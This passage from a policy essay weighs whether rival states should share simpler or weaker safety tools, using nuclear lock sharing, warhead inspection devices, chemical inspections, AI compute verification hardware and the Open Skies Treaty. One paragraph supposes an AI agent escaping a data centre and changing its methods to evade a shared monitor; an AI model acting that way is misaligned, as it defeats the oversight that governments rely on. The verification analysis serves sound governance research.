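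In Ding's argument, sharing depends on whether the technology is basic or complex and whether technical cooperation is weak or robust. States can share basic technology even when cooperation is weak, as the United States did with the Soviet Union. They can also share complex technology if cooperation is robust, as happened with Russia. When the technology is complex and cooperation is weak, states refuse to share, as happened with China and Pakistan. Sharing should be easiest when the technology is basic and cooperation is robust, but none of the four cases combines the two.

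### The Soviet Union, China and Pakistan

Between 1961 and 1963, a period that includes the Cuban missile crisis, the United States shared information about basic PALs with the Soviet Union, the country most likely to attack it. The two sides' weapons scientists did not have close working relations until long afterward. This is good evidence that a leader will give away a simple safety technology without trusting the recipient.

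The history of sharing nuclear locks is much weaker evidence that the recipient will use the technology. Thomas Reed, a former US Secretary of the Air Force, writes that the Americans first approached the Soviets in 1971, and that the Soviets weren't interested because they relied on people watching other people. A former Soviet general has implied that his country did have technical controls at some point. Even if the Soviets built their own locks, it is hard to tell how much American help contributed.

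China seemed more willing to learn from the United States. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls its eagerness and says the two countries began working together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after the political opening of the early 1970s. Despite this cooperation, the United States withheld complex weapon safety technology from China between 1990 and 1999. That period ended with a congressional investigation into alleged Chinese espionage against American weapons programmes, so distrust may explain the refusal as well as the technology's complexity does.

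Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the United States withheld complex technology from it until at least 2003. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought this kind of refusal was a mistake. He wanted any country that "joins the club" to get help with PALs, and named India, Pakistan, China and Iran. But *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, reports that US policymakers feared better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness. A simpler lock that Pakistan trusted would have raised the same fear, because the fear didn't depend on how complicated the technology was.

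### How American and Russian scientists came to share more

The Russian case, from 1994 to 2007, is the only one in which the United States shared complex technology. It centres on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX), an agreement the two governments signed in December 1994.

The scientists had started earlier. In *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023), participants describe how a Soviet delegation came to Washington in November 1991, a month before the Soviet Union dissolved, and asked for emergency equipment and containers for storing plutonium. The two sides then worked on a container to protect the plutonium cores of dismantled warheads in an accident. In December 1992, Russian specialists visited Sandia National Laboratories, the American laboratory that led the container work, to review the design and the first impact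 and fire tests. On the same trip, they asked for a meeting about dismantling the warheads.

Washington was slow to respond, so the laboratories went ahead with smaller projects, with permission from the State and Energy Departments. By the end of September 1993 they had 40 under way, worth only $500,000 in total, and had met several hundred Russian specialists. *Surety Technology Symposia 1993-1994*, from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, documents the technical meetings from this time. Rady Ilkaev, who led much of the work for the Russian weapons laboratories, recalled that trust grew "step by step" and that success with the containers showed both sides they could cooperate on sensitive subjects.

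RAND also credits earlier contact between experts for the success of PAL sharing with the Soviet Union. That explanation fits the 1990s better than Ding's case from 1961 to 1963, when the technology was simple enough to share without such contact.

The agreement, *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994), also shows how cautious the two governments remained. They could exchange only unclassified information, and only on safety during dismantlement, protection of warheads "through external means", and advice on which information about warhead design was safe to publish. A joint committee had to approve the programme by consensus, and either government could leave with six months' notice. These terms left little room for sharing the design of a lock inside a warhead.

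A strong container, by contrast, fitted these terms well. It protects what is inside without revealing how a warhead works, so neither side had a reason to make it weaker than it could be, and it had to meet strict international standards. This part of the Russian case supports limiting disclosure rather than capability.

The good relations depended on conditions that may not recur. Russian laboratories were desperately short of money, and Sandia spent at least 80 percent of its funds for the collaboration in Russia. The leaders of both countries supported the work. Even so, K. David Nokes of Sandia said the American bureaucracy was "geared to preventing collaboration with the Russians". His colleague Roger Hagengruber thought the relationship later suffered because government involvement became clumsy and because companies and former officials tried to profit from it, which made the Russian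 security service more suspicious.

### A simple tool is not necessarily an old one

The Soviet case supports part of the argument for deliberately keeping shared safety tools less capable than the best AI systems. A country can share a tool that is easy to explain and copy even with a hostile rival, which can then build its own version without installing anything foreign. A more advanced lock would probably have been harder to share, even if the United States had wanted to.

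But the basic lock that the United States shared was roughly what it was installing on its own weapons. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in NATO in June 1962, while the United States was sharing the idea with the Soviets. American scientists were already working on locks that were harder to bypass, but did not show that the approach worked until 1964. The basic lock was simple because the technology was new, so nobody had to weaken it to share it.

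Offering China or Pakistan a 1962-style lock in the 1990s would have been a much better test of deliberately sharing less advanced technology. By Ding's reasoning, either country could have received one without years of technical contact, but his cases include no such offer. Perhaps American officials thought an old lock would do too little good to justify the political damage, or perhaps politics would have prevented any offer. In either case, proposing a simpler lock would not have overcome the refusal to share.

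The Russian case weakens the argument for keeping shared tools further behind the best AI systems. If rivals can build trust through joint work, they could start with a simple tool and use the experience to agree on a better one, much as the container project led to talks about warheads. But they might keep the simple tool because replacing it would require another difficult negotiation.

### When a better lock invites more risk

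Some critics object to sharing safety technology at all, because a state that feels safer may take more risks. American history gives this objection some support. The US armed forces resisted nuclear weapon locks (PALs) for years, and accepted them partly because locked weapons could be spread over more bases in a crisis. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy halted the dispersal of nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way. The locks made each weapon safer, but they also made it acceptable to send more weapons abroad.

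Whether the total risk rises depends on how much the lock helps and how many more weapons the state keeps ready to fire as a result. Suppose a lock reduces the chance of unauthorised use by 80 percent for each ready weapon. If the state then keeps five times as many weapons ready, the total risk stays the same. If it keeps six times as many, the risk rises by about a fifth. With a weaker lock that only halves the chance, doubling the number of ready weapons is enough to cancel the benefit.

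A weak safety tool is more dangerous than a strong one if its users trust it just as much, because they take the same extra risks with less protection. Keeping shared safety tools less capable than the best AI systems would avoid this problem only if the members knew how weak their tool was and took fewer risks.

RAND applies the objection to AI by comparing safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. China might put a somewhat safer but still unreliable AI system into military use, where a failure could start a crisis. But RAND's commentary contains no evidence of how often this happens with AI, and a state in a race may deploy its systems whether or not they are safe.

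### How far the lesson carries over to AI

Ding's study is useful for AI mainly because it identifies what to look for when two rivals consider sharing a tool. It cannot show how often a tool's simplicity will persuade them to share it, because it covers only four cases, and in all of them the United States was the state deciding whether to share. Factors other than simplicity could also explain the important differences between the cases. American officials had political reasons to refuse China and Pakistan, and the exchange with Russia began when the Cold War was ending and Russian scientists needed money.

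Sharing PALs was also a one-off transfer of knowledge. The United States did not have to run Soviet locks, agree on updates or share control of the codes. A shared AI monitor would need some form of all three, and a state could not build it from a short description. The closest match in AI would be a published method that each country uses to build its own tool. WSSX had a joint committee, but it governed an exchange of information, not a device both countries depended on.

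AI safety research can also make AI more capable, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND points out that discoveries in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model mostly to check whether it is safe, have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs.

Finally, a large AI model, even an old one, is not simple in the way an early PAL was, so Ding's findings favour meters, fixed rules and written procedures over old models.

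### Calls for an AI equivalent

The idea of sharing an AI version of the PAL is older than Ding's article. Jason Matheny, who later became head of RAND, called for one, as did the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that finished its work in 2021. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such comparisons, treats Ding's work as a guide to whether "Permissive Action Links for AI" would be feasible, since complex technology requires close cooperation and great trust.

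More recent proposals focus less on handing over a device. In January 2025, RAND recommended that the United States start with subjects such as incident reporting and risk management, which reveal less than technical work and might build the contacts needed for it. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from Sandia, proposes that the American national laboratories help lead talks with China. Those talks would be an AI equivalent of the meetings that preceded WSSX, but China's AI companies are thriving competitors and do not need the money that drew in Russian laboratories.

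Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is more willing to share techniques. If a method made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he argues, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. His test compares the gain in safety with the gain in capability, regardless of how new the method is. He also thinks the two countries can talk usefully without trusting each other. Ding's cases suggest that such talks will work for general approaches to testing, but detailed exchanges of elicitation techniques will be much harder.

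Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military strikes by itself. According to the report, neither government has explained how this will work. One way to enforce such a rule would be a coded switch, similar to a PAL, that only a person can operate. Each country could build its own from a shared description, without installing anything made by the other.

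## Whether simpler instruments are easier to trust

If two countries each build their own coded switch, neither has to rely on the other's hardware. Inspection is harder because a single device has to examine one country's secrets and produce a result the other country can believe. Scientists have been trying to build such a device for nuclear warheads since about 1990, and one team thinks a 1970s processor may be the solution. If the team is right, a shared tool can be decades behind the best technology and still do some jobs equally well.

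### Inspecting a warhead without seeing it

Suppose two states agree to dismantle warheads, and an inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. The nuclear material inside gives off gamma rays, and the pattern of their energies depends on the material's amount, composition and arrangement. This pattern could identify the warhead, but it could also help an expert work out the design, so the owner keeps it secret.

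An information barrier measures an object, hides the readings and shows only "pass" or "fail". Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain why it is hard for both sides to trust such a device. The object's owner must be sure that the device won't leak secrets, even if it malfunctions, while the inspector must be sure that the owner hasn't hidden a switch in it that produces a pass on demand. To rule out such a switch, the inspector may want to examine the device after the measurement, when it could still contain the owner's secrets.

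In the early 2000s, American officials showed visiting Russian inspectors a green light as proof that some weapon components were genuine. One of the Russians said it proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads*.

Some information barriers use the attribute method, which checks whether an object has certain properties, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The parties have to negotiate the properties and thresholds in advance, and a measurement can take hours. The template method instead compares the object with a recording of a warhead that both sides accept as real, perhaps one that the inspector picked at random from a missile. It needs only a simple detector and a few minutes. But the recording is secret, so the owner has to protect it, and the inspector has to be sure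 that nobody has replaced it.

Most designers of information barriers said they wanted simplicity, but few achieved it. One American system used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine them. Its successor ran a version of Windows XP. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor, told Princeton Engineering that people keep adding features until they have a device that "no one really understands completely". By 2019, after about thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated an information barrier that satisfied both the owner and the inspector.

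### A warhead detector built on an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser built their prototype around the 6502, the processor in many early home computers and arcade machines. It has 4,237 transistors, while modern processors have billions. The researchers had several reasons to expect both sides to trust it.

A processor as slow as the 6502 has little spare capacity for a hidden cheating program. Its makers in the 1970s are also very unlikely to have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet designed. Engineers understand the chip unusually well. Enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its entire circuit from the pictures and built a working copy out of separate transistors.

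The processor's lack of spare capacity is the only reason for trusting it that depends on its being weak. Its age and publicly known design would be just as reassuring if it were a thousand times faster.

The prototype uses an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s and a standard sodium iodide detector. A gamma ray that hits the detector's crystal causes a flash of light, which a sensor turns into a pulse of voltage. Rays with more energy produce higher pulses. Kütt and Glaser built two cards for the computer, one to power the sensor and one to measure the pulses. The computer sorts the pulses by height into 256 channels.

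Welding rods containing thorium surround the crystal and emit gamma rays of a known energy. The program finds these rays in the data and uses them to correct the energy scale. After 262,144 pulses it stops counting and merges the channels into 12 wide energy bins. The counting takes just over two minutes at 2,000 pulses a second, a typical rate for inspecting a warhead from a metre away.

The program then compares the result with the template by a chi-squared test:

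χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the number of pulses measured in bin i, Tᵢ is the number in the template, and the sum covers all 12 bins. If the template has 10,000 pulses in a bin and the new measurement has 10,100, that bin adds 1 to the total, about as much as chance alone would produce. If the measurement has 10,500, the bin adds 25. The object passes if the total is below a threshold the two sides have agreed on.

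Kütt and Glaser used a small source of radioactive cobalt as the genuine object. They made the fake by adding a little radioactive caesium to the same source. They made a template from 150 measurements of the cobalt, then tested the genuine object and the fake 150 times each. The scores formed two clearly separate groups.

The old computer also performed essentially as well as a modern detector system in a direct comparison, because the crystal limits how finely either can separate energies. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. According to Princeton Engineering, the device cost about $250.

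### What the experiment left open

The experiment used weak laboratory sources instead of warheads. Real warheads of the same type differ somewhat in age and manufacture, so their scores would be more spread out. The parties might then have to raise the threshold, which would make it easier for a good fake to pass.

It also didn't test whether any state would accept the device. Glaser called it a proof of concept and invited others to make it simpler or find a way to defeat it.

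An inspector would still need to check that the chip really is a 6502, because an owner could put a modern chip in an old casing. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways to confirm a component's age. The parts around the processor need checking too. Their cards contain ready-made components, including a power supply module, which they say would be easy to replace with simpler parts.

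A follow-up paper, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020), proposed storing the template on a punched card. At every inspection, the device would display the card's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if the data are altered but doesn't reveal the data. This would let the inspector confirm that the owner was using the same card as before. The owner could also cover the card with a mask with holes in agreed places, and cut more holes later if the two countries grew to trust each other more.

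Glaser and colleagues also reported 100 measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, all of which passed easily. These were made in 2017, before the Apple IIe prototype was published, and they are better evidence for the matching method than for the old processor. The American nuclear weapons plant Pantex has used the method since 1994, in a template system that confirms the identity of plutonium cores in containers. A later system based on it needs only 16 numbers per object. But Pantex was checking American weapons for the United States, so it didn't have to convince a rival. As of 2020, no inspector had been able to authenticate an information barrier.

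### Chemical inspections with a restricted library

Chemical weapons inspectors use modern instruments but sometimes agree not to use all of the instruments' capabilities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants to confirm that they make what their owners declared. Its inspectors mainly use a machine that separates a sample into its components and records the masses of their fragments. Software then searches the OPCW's own database for matching patterns. Around 2014, the database contained about 5,000 chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention.

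Inspectors can normally search large commercial libraries as well, which helps them identify ordinary chemicals. But some companies insist on a restricted mode that excludes these libraries to protect trade secrets. The OPCW acknowledges that this may prevent its chemists from fully working out what is in a sample.

In restricted mode, a secret ingredient in a new medicine produces no match, as the company wants, but so does a chemical weapon that is missing from the database. Inspectors may not be able to tell the two apart. The OPCW recognises the risk that a plant could be making a banned chemical that the database lacks, and it responds by continuing to add entries.

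Inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, give one to the inspected state, use two on site and keep five in reserve. The team leader can also recommend sending samples to outside laboratories, and at least two laboratories must then analyse them. But if the on-site analysis finds nothing suspicious, the inspectors may see no reason to ask for this. When the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack, its chemists are allowed to look for any substance, including ones not in the database.

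Each year, the OPCW's laboratory and its partner laboratories measure more chemicals for the database. Outside experts check the data, and the OPCW's Executive Council, made up of member states, approves the new entries. This process helps prevent false alarms, which the OPCW considers one of the biggest problems with chemical analysis because wrongly accusing a state has serious political consequences. But a newly discovered chemical won't be in the database until the next update.

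The restricted mode is a real example of weakening a shared tool to satisfy the people it inspects, but it doesn't show that the companies would have refused an unrestricted analysis. It also limits only what inspectors may identify and leaves the machine as sensitive as before. A shared AI monitor that recognised only an agreed list of violations would need updates much more often than once a year.

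### Which parts of an AI inspection device both sides must trust

An inspector who wants to know what a data centre is doing could rely on security features inside the AI chips, which would record the chips' work and sign the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds serious problems with this approach. The inspector may not trust the companies that designed and made the chips, and chip designers often put speed ahead of security. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module from Intel. If AI chips had a hardware flaw that couldn't be repaired, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

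The alternative is to watch the AI chips with separate devices, such as power sensors and taps that copy data from network cables. The report recommends that these devices have open designs that are "as simple as possible" and that both sides have examined. It also favours simple software. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, but some programs that keep computing jobs separate have only tens of thousands. A security expert interviewed for the report thought such a program could be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive checks.

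The report's argument for separate devices is that their designers can concentrate on security, their makers can use suppliers the inspector trusts, and technicians can add them to existing data centres. None of these advantages depends on their being old. However, the devices are less precise because they observe the AI chips from outside.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a "guarantee processor" that would sit beside each AI chip and check whether its work follows agreed rules. They expect it to be easier to audit than the AI chip because it can be smaller, simpler and slower, and its makers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. To make a hidden backdoor less dangerous, each device could contain three of these processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree.

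But this processor can't be as primitive as a 6502. Petrie and Aarne want it to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it needs about 1/192 of the computing power of a leading AI chip. They also want the parties to be able to update it, which would let the parties fix mistakes but give them more to check.

The original idea was for these devices to enforce international rules entirely by themselves, contain no software bugs and be impossible to tamper with. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of this idea are probably infeasible, at least in early versions.

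Making a chip that both sides trust is difficult even if the design is public, because the factory might have changed it. To check a modern chip, inspectors may have to strip away as many as 100 layers and scan them with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so they can check only a sample of the chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several.

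### A design that needs no shared processor

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way around this problem. They would put a device on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash the data passing through and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the owner would keep the original data.

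Later, the inspector would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would check it against the work the owner had declared, without showing the data to the inspector. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 random records gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false one.

Each side uses its own processors and checks the other's. The inspector's processor computes the hashes, and a passive splitter, a glass component that divides light, gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspector. The owner can then recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else is getting out. The inspector's processor could still leak secrets by sending its hashes slightly early or late, so a processor belonging to the owner releases them at fixed times. Another splitter lets the inspector confirm that the owner's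 processor hasn't changed the hashes.

The device also has to replace certain numbers in the network traffic with random ones, because the owner could hide messages in the originals. If either side chose the replacements alone, it could hide messages in them too. So each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number randomly.

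Both sides still have to trust the splitters, which are much easier to inspect than a chip, and be sure that the data centre has no hidden radio or unmonitored cable. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar system in which the only parts both sides must trust are analogue components that can be inspected.

Nobody has yet built and tested the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would still leave a large gap, because an AI model's answers can vary slightly even when it repeats the same calculation, and an owner could hide data in these variations. In the worst case, the owner of a centre with 200,000 AI chips could smuggle out about 40 million bits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Closing this gap mainly requires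 making the calculations exactly repeatable, so that an inspector could detect any change.

None of these proposals relies on old processors, and a very old one couldn't keep up with data-centre traffic. The Apple IIe needs 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray, and a typical data-centre cable can carry 5 million bits in that time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 possible mechanisms and finds that the ones most needed for checking a treaty, including meters built into AI chips, are also the least mature. For now, negotiators can't choose a proven older device, as they might for inspecting a warhead.

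### A simple instrument is not a weak one

An instrument is simple if outsiders can check how every part of it works, and weak if it does its job badly. The Apple IIe detector is simple but not weak, because a faster computer would hardly improve its measurements. The restricted chemical analysis is weaker than the full version, but the machine is no easier to check. Last year's large AI model is likewise weaker than this year's but no simpler.

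An older AI model may share one advantage of the 6502 processor. If its developer published the weights before anyone proposed a shared monitor, the developer is unlikely to have designed a backdoor for that monitor. This advantage depends on the publication date, so it would be just as valuable in a stronger model. It is also shrinking, because researchers now discuss AI treaties openly and developers can foresee how rivals might use their models.

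Some AI rules need only a simple instrument. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting how fast data can move in and out of a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips at different sites must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would need to monitor the equipment but wouldn't have to see any code. The limit would be less effective if developers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

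For tasks that need an AI model close to the frontier, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that rivals could separate the powerful hardware that repeats and analyses the work from small, simple, security-critical parts. These parts compute hashes, compare results and control what information gets out, and only one side needs to trust each of them.

Rivals could make the parts of a shared safety tool that control information as simple as possible without weakening the model that does the analysis. That model could still miss a violation.

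## What became of weaker shared systems

Rivals used some shared systems for years even though they were designed to miss things. Members of the Open Skies Treaty agreed to photograph each other's territory with cameras much weaker than those of spy satellites. The network that detects nuclear tests is also less capable than the best national systems, and its members negotiated what it would contain. In two other cases, the United States imposed the limit alone, by degrading the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) and by letting companies export only weak encryption.

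These cases can show whether anyone took part because a system was weak, whether users could switch to another one, and whether anyone could raise the limit in time.

### What the Open Skies cameras could see

In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet Union regarded such flights as espionage and thought the United States had more to gain from them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). In the 1980s, Soviet negotiators still worried that an inspecting state could hide intelligence equipment on its own aircraft and use it to study sites unrelated to the inspection, according to UNIDIR's *Open Skies*.

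President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up his country. Negotiators finished the treaty in March 1992. Its text, in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), allows four kinds of sensor. Their ground resolution, the smallest distance at which two objects on the ground still appear separate, may be no finer than 30 centimetres for photographic and video cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and 3 metres for radar.

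Negotiators chose 30 centimetres so that observers could identify military vehicles and aircraft, but not technical details such as a tank's antenna, according to *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (2018) by Hartwig Spitzer, a physicist who followed the treaty from its beginnings.

The cap applies to the resolution of the picture, whatever camera takes it. A camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 3,000 metres would resolve roughly 15 centimetres from 1,500 metres, so members have to work out a minimum height for each camera. Members could buy better cameras without reopening the treaty, as long as they flew higher. *When better resolution is not good*, a 1996 paper, describes how hard engineers worked to hit the permitted resolution exactly in different weather and flight conditions.

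Other rules dealt with the fear of hidden equipment. Every sensor had to be commercially available to all members. The sensors stayed covered on the way to the observation area, and crews could remove the covers only from outside the aircraft. Officers from the observed country flew along. Both sides received copies of the images, and other members could buy them.

The observers also had to reveal their route about 24 hours before take-off. That gave the host time to cover sensitive equipment, so the flights were most useful for observing things that are hard to move, such as airfields, barracks and missile sites.

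### Whether the limits brought in members

The treaty took effect in January 2002 and eventually had 34 members, which carried out more than 1,500 flights, according to Davis in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The members included the two states that mattered most, the United States and Russia.

It is harder to tell how much the camera limits contributed. Moscow had already accepted other kinds of inspection under Gorbachev, so its attitude to openness had changed before the parties agreed on the 30-centimetre limit. Even with that limit, the Russian military feared espionage and opposed ratification. In *Cooperative transparency*, Spitzer (2019) considers a deadlock between President Boris Yeltsin and parliament a more important reason for the delay than the military's opposition. By the time Russia ratified the treaty in 2001, it had come to see the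 flights as a cheap way to get information, so it joined at least partly because of what the system could do.

Woolf (2019), in *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty*, recalls a different worry among some American senators and witnesses in 1992. They were concerned that members without satellites would now get pictures of the United States, and that the pictures might leak. They did not mind Russia taking such pictures, since its satellites already did. A cap on resolution presumably made these risks easier to accept.

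No state had to choose between capped and uncapped versions of the treaty. The cap may have been necessary, but the equal flight quotas and shared images were also attractive, and Spitzer credits reciprocal access to data with helping the treaty last as long as it did.

### Why weak pictures were useful

Experts told the Senate in 1992 that neither the United States nor Russia would learn much from the flights. The flights mainly benefited states without spy satellites, including the Baltic states, Finland, Norway, Poland and Ukraine. These states could photograph a neighbour themselves or join a flight on another member's aircraft, so they did not have to ask an ally what its satellites had seen. SWP, a German research institute, argued that national satellites could not replace the flights because few states have them.

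The pictures were also easy to share, because every Open Skies member knew what the cameras could do. A government that publishes a spy satellite's image, by contrast, reveals how good the satellite is. Riddle notes that the Open Skies images' lower classification made them usable in diplomacy. Lavikainen (2020), in *Turbulence in arms control*, reports that 22 flights over Russia during the first phase of the war in Ukraine let members observe Russian military activity. After Russia seized Ukrainian naval vessels in late 2018, the United States and several partners flew over Ukraine to show support.

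Treaty members also had good reason to believe the pictures, because both sides had people on the aircraft and processed the images together. Steffan Watkins, a Canadian expert on the treaty, called the result "incontrovertible proof" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Debates Role of Satellites in Open Skies Treaty*. Commercial satellite images lack these shared checks, and a government that dislikes what they show can call them doctored.

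Even the United States found uses for the Open Skies flights. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos (*Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*, 2020) that the flights had helped to map Russian railway lines, which are hard to photograph in a single satellite pass. Unlike satellites, aircraft can also fly below clouds and along a chosen route.

A shared AI monitor could have a similar advantage over a better secret one. If a state accuses its rival of letting an agent escape from a data centre, other governments will more readily believe a log that both sides helped collect than a classified assessment. But the monitor must first detect the escape, and an AI agent can change its methods to avoid detection much faster than an army can move an airfield.

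### How commercial satellites caught up

Until June 2014, the US government did not let American companies sell satellite images sharper than 50 centimetres. It then eased the limit to 25 centimetres for the company DigitalGlobe, as Spatial Source's *US relaxes limit on satellite resolution* (2014) reported. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, later wrote that anyone could buy 25-centimetre images, but it seems to have confused the legal limit with what was on sale. DigitalGlobe's newest satellite had a design resolution of 31 centimetres, according to Spaceflight Now. DigitalGlobe's *WorldView-3 first images* announced that the company could deliver 30-centimetre images to all its customers from 21 February 2015.

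The treaty's cap on its cameras never changed, and commercial satellites matched them about 13 years after the treaty took effect. In December 2021, the company Albedo received a licence to sell 10-centimetre images, which show nine times as many points in the same area as 30-centimetre ones (Albedo's *Approved for 10cm* (2021)).

The permitted infrared scanners would have stayed ahead of commercial satellites for longer. Spitzer points out that their 50-centimetre resolution is far better than the tens of metres that commercial heat-sensing satellites can resolve. But in 2021, Graef writes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, members still used only two of the four permitted sensor types, photographic and video cameras. Germany had planned to fly a thermal camera, but in 2018 the US Congress restricted funding for American delegates to vote on infrared and radar sensors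 unless the president certified that Russia was fully complying with the treaty. The system therefore became obsolete partly because its members did not use sensors they had already agreed to allow.

### The quarrel over permitted cameras

Companies that photograph land from the air began replacing film with digital cameras around 2000. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, whose members decide by consensus, adopted rules for digital cameras in May 2010. Russia's digital system was the first to be certified, in 2014. Digital cameras therefore took about 14 years longer to reach shared inspection aircraft than to reach industry, even though the change left the 30-centimetre cap on image resolution in place.

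The United States was even slower. Its Defense Department ordered an upgrade in 2012 but did not ask companies for proposals until 2015. The Stimson Center estimates that the work would have cost perhaps $45 million, and blames the delay on the low priority the Pentagon gave to the flights.

American officers then complained about Russia's cameras. Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that Russia gained "a significant advantage" from the amount of data and what it could do with that data after the flight. Supporters of the treaty replied that the cameras were on general sale, stayed within the cap and were just as available to the United States.

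Both sides had a point. The cap on resolution did not fully limit what an observer could learn, because a digital image is easier to copy, enhance and compare with thousands of others than a film image of the same resolution. But the member countries had foreseen new cameras and approved digital ones, and American forces fell behind because they didn't buy them. A cap on a shared AI tool's score on one test could be incomplete in the same way. A newer model with the permitted score might still be faster, cheaper to run in large numbers or better at combining evidence.

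In September 2018, the members met near Moscow to certify two new Russian aircraft and their digital cameras. Every delegation except the American one signed. On 19 September, eight days after the event ended, the US government announced that it was ready to sign, but it did not publish its reasons for the delay. Any member could block an upgrade by refusing to sign, even if the upgrade broke no rule.

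### Why the United States and Russia left

The United States announced its withdrawal in May 2020 and left on 22 November. Russia followed on 18 December 2021.

The American government argued that the system was out of date. Marshall Billingslea, the president's envoy for arms control, said that technology had overtaken "wet film and antiquated aircraft" and that anyone could download comparable satellite images in seconds. The two American aircraft were nearly 60 years old, and the United States completed only 64 percent of its planned flights over Russia in 2017, partly because of breakdowns.

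But the main official reason was that Russia had broken the treaty. It had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also banned flights within 10 kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it treats as independent states. In 2019 it refused to let an American and Canadian flight observe a military exercise. Russia denied breaking the treaty and said some of the restrictions were for flight safety.

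The United States also accused Russia of using the images to choose targets for missiles. Critics found this hard to reconcile with the argument about obsolescence, since a camera that reveals nothing new can't also be a serious intelligence threat. Both complaints could be true if the flights helped Russia, whose satellites had weaknesses, more than they helped the United States. In that case, the American complaint would be that the shared cameras were too good for one of the members, and sharper cameras would have made the problem worse.

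Lavikainen adds a broader political cause. Influential Republicans believed that many treaties limiting American action were against the national interest, and the Trump administration had already left two other arms control agreements. Joe Biden criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but in May 2021 his administration decided not to rejoin. It too gave Russia's violations as a main reason, and could explain its decision without citing the age of the cameras.

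Obsolescence explains even less about Russia's exit. After the Americans left, Russia demanded written promises that the remaining members would not pass images of its territory to the United States and would allow flights over American bases in Europe. Russia would have had little reason to care who received the images if it had thought they were worthless. Sixteen European members rejected Russia's deadline but offered to keep talking.

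The great powers' better satellites probably made the treaty easier to abandon, and may also explain why the Pentagon neglected its treaty aircraft. But distrust and disputes over territory were the main causes of the treaty's decline, and they had interrupted the flights before. No regular flights took place in 2018 because Georgia would not agree to a flight plan for the year that included a Russian visit.

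### The members that remain

Thirty-two states still belong to the treaty, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. They include most of NATO, along with Ukraine, Georgia, Belarus, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. The commission still exists, and members held a review conference in October 2025.

A Belarusian diplomat told the conference that the two withdrawals had cut the area the treaty covers by 80 percent (BelTA's *MFA* (2025)). Almost a third of all observation flights used to go over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members agreed long ago not to fly them over each other. Belarus has no observation aircraft of its own, and says Germany and Romania refused to discuss renting it one because of the political and military situation.

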